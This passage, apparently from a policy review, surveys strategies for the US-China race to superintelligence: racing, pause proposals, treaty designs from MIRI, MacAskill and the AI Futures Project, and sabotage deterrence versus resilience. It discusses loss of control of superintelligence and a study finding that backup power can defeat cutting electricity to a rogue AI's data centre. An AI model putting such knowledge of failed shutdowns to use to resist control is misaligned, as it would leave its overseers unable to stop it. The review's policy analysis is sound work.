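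Amodei's latest statement came on 6 December 2026. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he opposes a pause by the United States alone but would support a global one that included China. He thinks a global pause could give safety researchers at least another year or two, and that governments should try for one even though he considers the chances "very low". He expects a more gradual slowdown instead, in which democracies would hold China back with export controls and better security, while the Chinese government would limit its own AI because it saw the technology as a threat to Communist Party rule. Jeong adds that Amodei wants to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones, and to hold international talks on limiting military uses of AI such as deadly biological weapons.

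So Amodei now wants the leaders to slow down, but he still wants China to remain behind them. The position is coherent, because each month added to their lead is a month the democracies can spend on safety. But China has little reason to see export controls as a safety measure if their purpose is to keep it in second place. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also questions whether a better AI model would outweigh differences in manufacturing, energy and alliances. If AI did become that powerful, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

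### Tegmark's reply

The physicist Max Tegmark centred his reply to the coalition plan on that last point. In a passage quoted by Mateusz, he argues that a Western race for superintelligence would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race", in which "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line", whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He would let countries keep building powerful AI, but only if its makers could show that it would stay under control.

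If Tegmark is right that no one could control the first superintelligence, it makes no difference who builds it, and a wide lead only brings the disaster forward. His comparison fails if the makers could probably control it, because the winner would then gain an enormous amount. Most supporters of a race accept that losing control is a real danger, but they think that a careful leader could greatly reduce it and that China would go ahead whatever the West did. Tegmark later described a camp within the AI safety community that considers superintelligence inevitable and so wants its own side to build it first.

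The claim that China would go ahead regardless is hard to test while American companies are rushing forward too, since Chinese leaders might be reacting to them. Supporters of racing also argue that someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is much more likely than loss of control has a reason to accept some risk from AI. Tegmark replies that it would still be crazy to build superintelligence without a convincing plan for controlling it. His reply is stronger against a country that races without such a plan than against one that uses its lead to stop and work on the problem, so the case for racing depends heavily on whether the leader really would stop.

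The democracies might also use their power badly. Current Affairs, an American magazine, objected in 2026 to the idea that good democracies must stop bad autocracies, partly because of how the United States was then treating other countries. It also found the word "entente" worrying. The alliance of that name between Britain, France and Russia did not prevent the First World War. Rendall and colleagues add that a monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator in the United States.

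### What the US government has done

American policy since 2025 has put much more weight on winning than on what to do with a lead. The White House titled its July 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" and will remove unnecessary regulations that stand in the way. It kept this position when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Leavy (2026) supported him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

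But the US government has not consistently tried to protect the country's lead. The action plan endorsed open-weight models, which anyone can download, including in China. The administration has repeatedly loosened export controls on AI chips and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's 2026 review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, finds that commercial deals and looser controls were not the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

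The administration has also shown little interest in using its lead to make AI safer, and Rendall and colleagues say it has shown little concern about alignment. This matters for Aschenbrenner's argument because he defends the race partly as a way to make AI safe. A government that wants to win but has no plan to slow down afterwards would take on the risks of his strategy without its main benefit. Supporters can fairly answer that a later administration might behave differently, and that it would need a lead to have that choice.

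### Getting through the uncertain period faster

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a separate argument for speed that does not depend on either side winning. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer such a period lasts, the more chances there are for a terrible mistake.

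Kreps also expects AGI to make such mistakes less common. She imagines using it to predict what would happen in a crisis, such as how a rival would react to a blockade or what damage sanctions would do at home. Governments and companies would build their own systems but agree on common ways to test them and present the results. If rival governments saw similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other. She accepts that AGI could make errors and that leaders might trust it too much, so she wants armed forces to test these systems early and agree on what to do when they fail.

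Her argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that each rival can see roughly how fast the other is progressing, for example from published test results or the amount of computing power in use. But a race gives governments and companies more reason to keep secrets, and Kreps says a country that opens up while its rival does not may end up at a disadvantage. Speed could then make the uncertainty worse, since rivals would have less time to work out what was happening.

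The second assumption is that AGI was still 15 to 30 years away when she wrote in 2025. In the same collection, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and there is much less to gain by hurrying. He also fears that rapid change would cause international crises because governments would have to cope with so much at once.

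Her historical example also fits the argument poorly. The United States already had the atomic bomb when the crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba began, so the bomb's arrival did not end the uncertainty. AGI may not have a clear moment of arrival, since people already disagree about whether it exists. Better predictions would also help mainly with wars caused by private information. They would not solve a commitment problem, and could make one worse if a declining state learned exactly how much power it was about to lose.

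### Rivalry without a winner

Some people who think rivalry could keep the peace want neither side to win. ISS African Futures argues that it is good that China has nearly caught up with the United States in AI. The only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so when no other country had them. Once the Soviet Union matched the United States, fear of destruction held both back, and they later created the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. On this view, the United States and China are likely to agree on rules for AI only if neither can expect to dominate the other. The institute would also stop developers from releasing the most capable models openly, because a balance between two governments would not restrain a terrorist group.

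Some argue that a balance in AI would keep the peace as the nuclear balance did during the Cold War. This is close to the opposite of Aschenbrenner's view that a tight race is the most dangerous kind. It avoids asking China to accept defeat. But the nuclear balance rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike. Two countries with equally good AI might have no such protection, and one breakthrough could put either far ahead. The Cold War was also less safe than this comparison implies, as the Cuban missile crisis showed. A balance in AI could steady relations if progress were slow enough, or nuclear deterrence strong enough, that neither side feared losing everything to a sudden advance by the other.

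## The case for an international agreement

Many supporters of an international agreement share Aschenbrenner's belief that superintelligence could decide the balance of power, but they oppose a race to build it. They argue that a country has the most reason to attack a rival's AI project when that project could end the country's independence. They want the United States and China to limit the most capable AI together, so that neither has to fear losing a race. Both governments would have to prefer such an agreement to racing, and it would have to leave them no worse off if it later collapsed.

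### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines what follows from two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which would take a very sudden leap in capability and some way to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The paper does not try to show that either assumption is true. It argues that the United States has a reason to race only if they hold, and that a race would then be extremely dangerous.

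A Chinese government that cared about survival and understood what the United States was building would want to stop it. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this, but none helps much. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but China could watch its energy use, construction and supply chains. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Better security could stop China from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but that would give China more reason to attack.

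Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that if the assumptions behind the case for racing are true, losing control is both more likely and more dangerous. An AI that could defeat any army would be very hard to stop. To give its owner a decisive advantage, it would also have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time to check that methods for controlling weaker AI still worked. Brundage's evidence about shorter testing periods suggests that competition is already reducing the time for such checks on a small scale.

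The United States could also lose its democracy even if it won the race. A small group that controlled such a powerful AI would have an overwhelming advantage over other Americans as well as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A race would increase this danger because the government would have to work quickly and in secret. This is a serious objection to racing to protect democracy, but it is weaker for someone who thinks American institutions would probably survive and that democracy would have no chance after a Chinese victory.

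None of this shows that a country should hold back alone. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build it. But if an agreement could cut the 20% to 5%, the same government would do better to wait. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would hold back if each trusted the other to do so.

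Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the winner of a race could completely dominate the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt this. They also think racing would make nuclear instability more likely and safety research less effective, and that cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits at much less risk. If they are right about domination, the case for racing is weaker, but war is also less likely, since a country that expects to survive losing has less reason to attack. Their case therefore depends more on the other dangers of a race, and on whether anyone can design an agreement that works.

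### A ban that could last for decades

The strictest detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty, which the United States and China would join first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join eventually, with sanctions if persuasion fails.

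The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The ban would start at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised AI for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

A limit on computing would not be enough by itself, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, developers would need only 10²⁴ operations for what once took about 8 × 10²⁵. A single discovery can also save years of work. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh. The treaty would therefore ban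 research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part of their plan but see no way to avoid it.

The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the council would approve short-notice inspections. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own facilities, though each would keep using its own intelligence services. Neither government would be likely to join without a veto. The arrangement gives other countries little power, but in return they would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

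The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting it once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years and agreed on which methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, during which the others could try to make sure it could not build superintelligence.

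While it held, the treaty would remove the sudden shift in power that makes preventive war tempting. MIRI also hopes it would give frightened governments an alternative to attacking each other. But the draft allows members to use force against a superintelligence project as a last resort, so it would not rule out war.

### A month to write the rules

William MacAskill, a philosopher who works with the research organisation Forethought, has proposed a much smaller commitment. In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill, 2026), he suggests that the United States promise to pause frontier AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion seems to be starting. A panel of experts would decide when that point had come, using measures such as AI test results and investment. MacAskill calls the idea work in progress and does not plan to take it further.

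During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on AI and on the problems rapid progress would create, including new weapons, who owns resources in space, and how to protect democracy once armies and police forces no longer need people. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused, let others check that they had, and did not try to steal American AI. The United States would probably still make the final decisions. MacAskill compares this with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter Americans wrote almost entirely.

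MacAskill wants leaders to negotiate late enough to see what is coming but before one country has far more power than the rest. China could then still make credible threats, so the United States would gain from an agreement that reduced the chance of theft, supply cuts or attack. If the American lead is about seven months, as ISS African Futures estimates, the plan's one-month pause would use up only a seventh of it.

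The plan's weakness is that if the United States became overwhelmingly powerful soon after the convention, it could ignore the treaties it had just signed. MacAskill replies that the United States might choose to keep its word, or that the treaties could require all further development to go through an international project. The second answer is better because it would limit the shift in power itself, but it would need a much bigger American concession than a month's delay. MacAskill also admits that his plan would do little good if AI improved over a few days or weeks, unless the pause began as soon as the experts gave the signal.

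### Ten years of slower progress

*AI 2040* (2026), by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, presents a third design, Plan A, as a year-by-year story. In the story, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is part of the project, counts a third world war among the dangers of a race, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

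Under Plan A, companies would keep training better models, but only in data centres that both governments could monitor. The two countries would set a ceiling on what new models could do and raise it together. Companies would have to publish almost everything about their research except the models themselves, so rivals could catch up and outsiders could look for dangers. Other countries with major AI programmes or a role in making AI chips would eventually join. Each government would regulate its own companies. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this would be more like the constant contact between American and Soviet staff in the Second World War than like signing a treaty and going home.

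Development would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs would work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, gives three reasons not to wait longer. Arms control agreements often collapse, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in 2026. The plan also assumes that each country might hide about 1.5% of its chips, which could be enough to build a decisive weapon in a little over ten years. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI would eventually need so little hardware that nobody could monitor it. The pause could continue if alignment remained unsolved, but these risks would grow.

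Around 2040, once experts were very confident that the AIs were aligned, governments would give them the final say over a few critical matters, including nuclear weapons. Human leaders would keep control of ordinary policy. This arrangement is meant to stop a reckless leader from starting a war or seizing power, but it would require trusting AI with the decision that many people most want humans to make.

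| | MIRI's draft treaty | MacAskill's convention | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | The United States and any country that also pauses | The United States and China, then other countries important to AI |
| What it limits | Large training runs and some research | All frontier development | The abilities of new models |
| How long | Perhaps decades | One month, or longer if needed | About ten years, or longer if needed |
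| Who holds power | The United States and China, each with a veto | Mainly the United States | National governments, mainly the United States and China |
| Who benefits | Members keep existing and specialised AI | The convention decides | Members share access to AI and the wealth it creates |
| How it ends | Researchers show that they can align superintelligence | Countries sign new treaties | Aligned AI takes over a few critical decisions, then superintelligence follows |

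### What an agreement would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI, burden industry and end the American lead. More people could die during a long delay if more advanced AI would have cured diseases sooner. The delay would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Astral Codex Ten argues that the right delay is decades at most, since the risk from AI falls as researchers make progress while the other risks build up.

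Plan A tries to avoid most of this cost by putting AI to work during the slowdown. In the story, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37, and people receive a share of the new wealth through a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan who once worked for the British government, doubts that robots could replace nearly all workers that quickly. If he is right, there would be much less wealth to share, and governments might find it harder to keep public support.

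### Who would watch the regulators

An agreement strong enough to stop the development of superintelligence would give governments new powers over chips, data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, and they suggest narrow legal limits and shared control to prevent this. They still think a race would be worse, because a handful of people might end up in charge of a superintelligence.

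Krier thinks Plan A underestimates this danger. He argues that moving power from AI companies to governments is a poor way to prevent tyranny, because states have caused more of history's horrors than businesses have. The AI Futures Project answers in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that under the plan private companies would keep building AI, there would be no world regulator, and more companies and countries would reach the frontier. It also points out that the American president can already take drastic action against AI companies. However, Plan A would also give officials access to much of what people say to their AI systems. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that only a small share of AI use would be fully private, and that nothing in the plan would force either government to respect even that privacy.

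The essay also finds that Plan A has no settled way to resolve disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes a discovery that American regulators consider dangerous, and the American president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. One of the plan's creators replied that they had debated how much structure to include, and that even this arrangement would be better than none. But a regime meant to prevent war should not depend on two leaders keeping their tempers. MIRI's draft handles disputes better because it sets a five-day deadline for answering a complaint and has a council that can arbitrate, although either founding member could still block a decision.

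### If the agreement collapses

A failed agreement could be more dangerous than no agreement, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). Under Plan A, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion could take less than a day.

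If one country could gain a decisive advantage in a day, the other might feel it had to attack at the first suspicion of cheating. Plan A would therefore let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal fails. Davidson doubts that leaders would wreck so much of their own economies. He would rather stop building new computing power at first and let algorithms improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would hate to scrap them. The drawback is that a secret project could steal better algorithms more easily than chips. Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall, but his criticism is strong, because the computing power added for prosperity during the slowdown would also increase the danger if the deal failed.

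He also worries that China would nearly catch up with the United States under Plan A and might then win a renewed race. But the chance to catch up is much of the reason China might sign. Astral Codex Ten expects an enforced tie to appeal to a country that is losing. American leaders would have to accept that tie to avoid a race they might not survive.

MIRI's draft has a milder form of the same problem. It would leave existing chips in use, so a country that openly broke the treaty might build superintelligence before others could react. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the chips and the factories that make them, which could give the world ten years or more of warning, but decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI. They also accept that leaders might have to choose between letting a rival's secret project finish and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence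 themselves.

### Getting to an agreement

Both countries would probably keep improving their AI while they negotiated, which Scher and colleagues warn would make an agreement harder to reach. Chips would spread, governments might build secret data centres, and someone might train a model that was already dangerous to use. If that happened, a limit on training would come too late, and governments would also need to control how people used existing models. A country that expected a limit soon might even rush to advance as far as possible before it took effect.

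MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps that can come before a treaty. The United States and China could promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, open a secure line between senior officials, and warn each other before large training runs. They could then test ways of checking compliance before agreeing on firm limits. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He believes Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies would slow China too. If he is right, the United States would risk less by moving first than supporters of a race suppose.

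Supporters of these plans do not expect governments to adopt them soon. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist yet, though a crisis or a near miss might create it. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if such a plan were carried out. He told Axios in *First look* (2026) that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen.

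## The case for deterrence and for resilience

Governments that reject a race and cannot agree on a treaty still face rivals building very powerful AI. One proposal is for each government to threaten to sabotage any AI project that might let a rival dominate it. Another is for each to make itself hard to defeat or cripple, so that it can safely wait to see what its rival's AI can really do. Both proposals draw on the Cold War, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether to protect the data centres that the most powerful AI depends on.

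### Peace through the threat of sabotage

The sabotage proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI. They call the proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the situation in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would destroy both.

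If the United States were close to building superintelligence and China were far behind, China would have a reason to stop the project, because it would face domination if the Americans controlled the AI and disaster if they didn't. It might also be able to stop it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that the largest projects need huge data centres that are hard to put underground. Most AI companies also have poor security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. An American government that expected sabotage would have less to gain from racing and might agree to slow down if China did too.

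Wildeford and Delaney explain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that this last step requires China to prefer a risk of war to American domination, and the United States to prefer slower AI to a war with China. They also found it unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. It is both, because Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to threaten sabotage whatever anyone advises, and they want to make those threats more orderly.

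Sabotage would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps would give the other side time to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss which projects would provoke an attack, let each other inspect data centres, and avoid protecting a project so heavily that rivals see the protection itself as a drastic step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* that such a regime would slow both sides, whereas a country in a race tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up.

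A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state would act before its rival's project was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM can therefore work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. But MAIM would also rely on the threat of a preventive attack to keep the peace, and such an attack could itself start a war.

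MAIM is only one part of the strategy, because a threat to bomb data centres would not stop terrorists from misusing AI. The second part is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI and the chips it needs away from such groups. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short statement of the strategy in TIME, proposes treating AI chips more like uranium, with careful records of where they go and built-in limits on what the best ones can do. The third part is competitiveness. The United States would secure its supplies of chips and military equipment and rely less on Taiwan, so a war over the island would do less damage to its AI industry. These aims can conflict with MAIM, since strict chip controls might provoke China, as Hendrycks himself has warned.

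### Knowing when to act

A state that threatens sabotage has to decide what would trigger it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that this red line must be one a rival has to cross to reach superintelligence, and that other states must be able to see when the rival crosses it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help.

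Critics reply that a country could approach that point in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. AI already does part of the work of building new AI, as Amodei has pointed out, and its share could rise smoothly until people contribute almost nothing. Abecassis adds that even developers struggle to predict a new model's abilities, which can improve considerably after training. He also worries that a recursion could be over before a foreign government noticed it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

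They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. But vagueness about the response is less of a problem than uncertainty about whether the event has happened. Everyone would know that the power grid had gone down, whereas rivals might disagree for months about whether AI research had become fully automatic.

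Governments may also know too little about each other's progress for deterrence to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's creators acknowledge. The creators hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it would need inspections to detect. It could demand inspections by threatening something else, such as harmless AI projects, but he expects states to resist such blackmail.

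Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects anyway, so governments would have some information to go on. They accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say the race to superintelligence creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are right that the race would cause much of it, but a government that had promised to attack at a certain point would be under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that had not.

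### Whether sabotage would work

Damage to an AI project may not last. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm famous for damaging Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He admits that this is a small sample.

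Even a government may struggle to turn off a data centre in its own country. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, studied whether American authorities could stop a dangerous AI by cutting its electricity. In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. A foreign attacker would not be bound by American law, but it would face the same backup systems and know less about where everything was.

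Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI still depends on enormous concentrations of hardware, and that a country that tried to hide or fortify them would lose time and money it could have spent on research. This is a good argument about the near future, but a rich government might decide that the loss was worth it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

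Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a different objection in a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Suppose a government values dominance at 100, and finishing the project would cost another 10. It gets nothing if it stops, and if it continues it gets, on average, 100 times the chance that sabotage fails, minus 10. It therefore does better to continue unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of working. A government that also expects a rival to build superintelligence once it stops will be even harder to deter.

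Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even if it didn't stop such a government. The threat of sabotage might steer developers away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and force them to spend money on protection. A state that pressed on through several rounds of sabotage would also make its intentions clear. These would be real benefits, but they would only slow a determined state, and rivals that still wanted to stop it would have to do something more drastic.

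Abecassis concludes that sabotaging AI projects would probably not be enough on its own, and that states would have to threaten wider punishment, which would increase the risk of war. He prefers red lines much further from superintelligence, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Other states could then see a violation earlier and would have longer to respond. In return, countries would give up some useful AI, as they would under MIRI's draft treaty.

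### Whether it would lead to war

China might decide that attacking American data centres was too dangerous even if it feared American superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American threat of a nuclear response to cyberattacks on the power grid, which Hendrycks and Khoja also use to defend vague red lines. If that threat protects the grid, it might protect data centres too. A missile strike would be even riskier for China than a cyberattack. The United States could also promise massive retaliation against anyone who sabotaged its AI.

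Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the RAND commentary's view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaying one project might require hitting fewer targets, since the biggest training runs use a few large sites, but preventing the other country from starting again elsewhere would be much harder. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each side would watch the other with growing paranoia, resulting in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

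Defenders of deterrence answer that a bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression and that sabotage can be self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments understand superintelligence better. But a government that believes it is acting in self-defence can still start a war, particularly if the other side sees its own project as ordinary research by private companies.

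In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in this chain of events. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American lead in superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

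| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects to lose its power but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

Delaney's percentages are personal judgements, and they depend on one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Still, they show why someone could find MAIM plausible but still think it a poor way to prevent war. For every three cases in which sabotage leads to restraint, the United States keeps going after a serious attack in about two. Not all of those two would become wars, but a government trying to avoid war would want to avoid all such cases.

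Delaney also shows that practical policy depends heavily on whether one wants MAIM to succeed. Its supporters might build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and forgo the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was happening. Someone who would rather the United States raced ahead might fortify data centres, spread training across many sites and threaten severe retaliation.

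### Preparing to ride it out

Some researchers at RAND would also protect AI infrastructure, but not to win a race. Mueller, a co-author of the commentary on MAIM, developed an alternative with David Frelinger. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that a race becomes especially dangerous when governments expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whether it arrives quickly or slowly.

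Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry and the systems it depends on more resilient, and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military forces. They would also keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, who will know more about what advanced AI can do. Their model is the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive an attack helped keep the peace. Because they do not want to hold back AI progress, they have no need to sabotage foreign projects. They would discourage a preventive attack on the United States by making it less likely to succeed.

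Mazarr describes a similar strategy in more detail and calls it Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would prepare the whole country for attacks and accidents involving AI, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and plans for working through disruption. It would hide, disperse and fortify parts of its AI industry and keep the ability to retaliate.

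Mazarr thinks this would be enough because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to help much more in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries, and factories would have to make what it designed. No single breakthrough would then let one country dominate the rest. He expects a growing number of separate dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to make a disease or an AI system causing harm by itself, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little to stop these.

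Resilience could also make second place easier to accept. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country's success depends on how much of AI's benefit is left after accidents, misuse and social disruption. Suppose one country adopts very advanced AI two years before another. Each gains 10 units of benefit a year from it, but AI-related damage takes away 4 a year from the early adopter and only 1 from the later one. The later adopter catches up six years after the early one started, and then pulls ahead. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to panic when a rival reached AGI first. But the later adopter has to survive those six years, and it might not if the early adopter could use its lead to disarm its rival.

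### What resilience leaves unsolved

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would not give researchers more time to make AI safe, because it would not slow AI down. Mazarr counts work on alignment and control as part of resilience, but a country can prepare for many accidents and still be helpless against a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

A promise not to attack would also be hard to trust. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough because the United States and China trust each other so little, and he also wants the United States to show restraint in how it uses new AI abilities. In the model in *Demonstrating Restraint*, the leading state sends its signal first, its rival then decides whether to attack, and the leader later chooses whether to abuse its power. The rival therefore has to decide before it knows whether the signal was honest.

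Protecting data centres could frighten a rival too. If the United States hid and fortified its AI projects, China might think it was preparing to build superintelligence where nobody could interfere. This is the best argument for keeping AI projects vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would invite panic. Mazarr's plan has a related problem, because he wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. If China did the same, each side would find it harder to get the information he thinks would keep both calm.

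### Which would do more to prevent war

If power shifts gradually, resilience is the better way to prevent war. A country that can absorb an attack and catch up later has little reason to attack its rival, and the rival has little to gain by attacking it. Small shifts also leave time for the kind of staged bargain Powell described. MAIM would add an unnecessary danger, because nuclear powers would have to plan attacks on each other over research that might never threaten them.

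The case for resilience is much weaker if one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage within months. The country falling behind would have a strong motive for preventive war, and if its rival had fortified its data centres, it might need a large attack to succeed. MAIM would at least offer smaller steps to try first. But it would keep the peace only if each side could recognise the danger in time, limited sabotage worked, and the leader chose to stop rather than retaliate. Mazarr's case for a gradual transition also predates the faster progress that Amodei described in 2026. Faster progress would leave less time to respond if one country pulled far ahead, though it does not mean that one will.

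The nuclear balance matters to both proposals. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the AGI race, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (1 − π)*D*/π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy and *D* is the damage from retaliation. This leaves aside the cost of the attack. If π is 0.1, the prize must be worth nine times the damage. If AI raised π to 0.9, a prize worth a ninth of the damage would be enough. The model assumes that a country in control of AGI would dominate completely, so its rival could not retaliate. If that is right, Mazarr's plan would fail, because it relies on the ability to retaliate.

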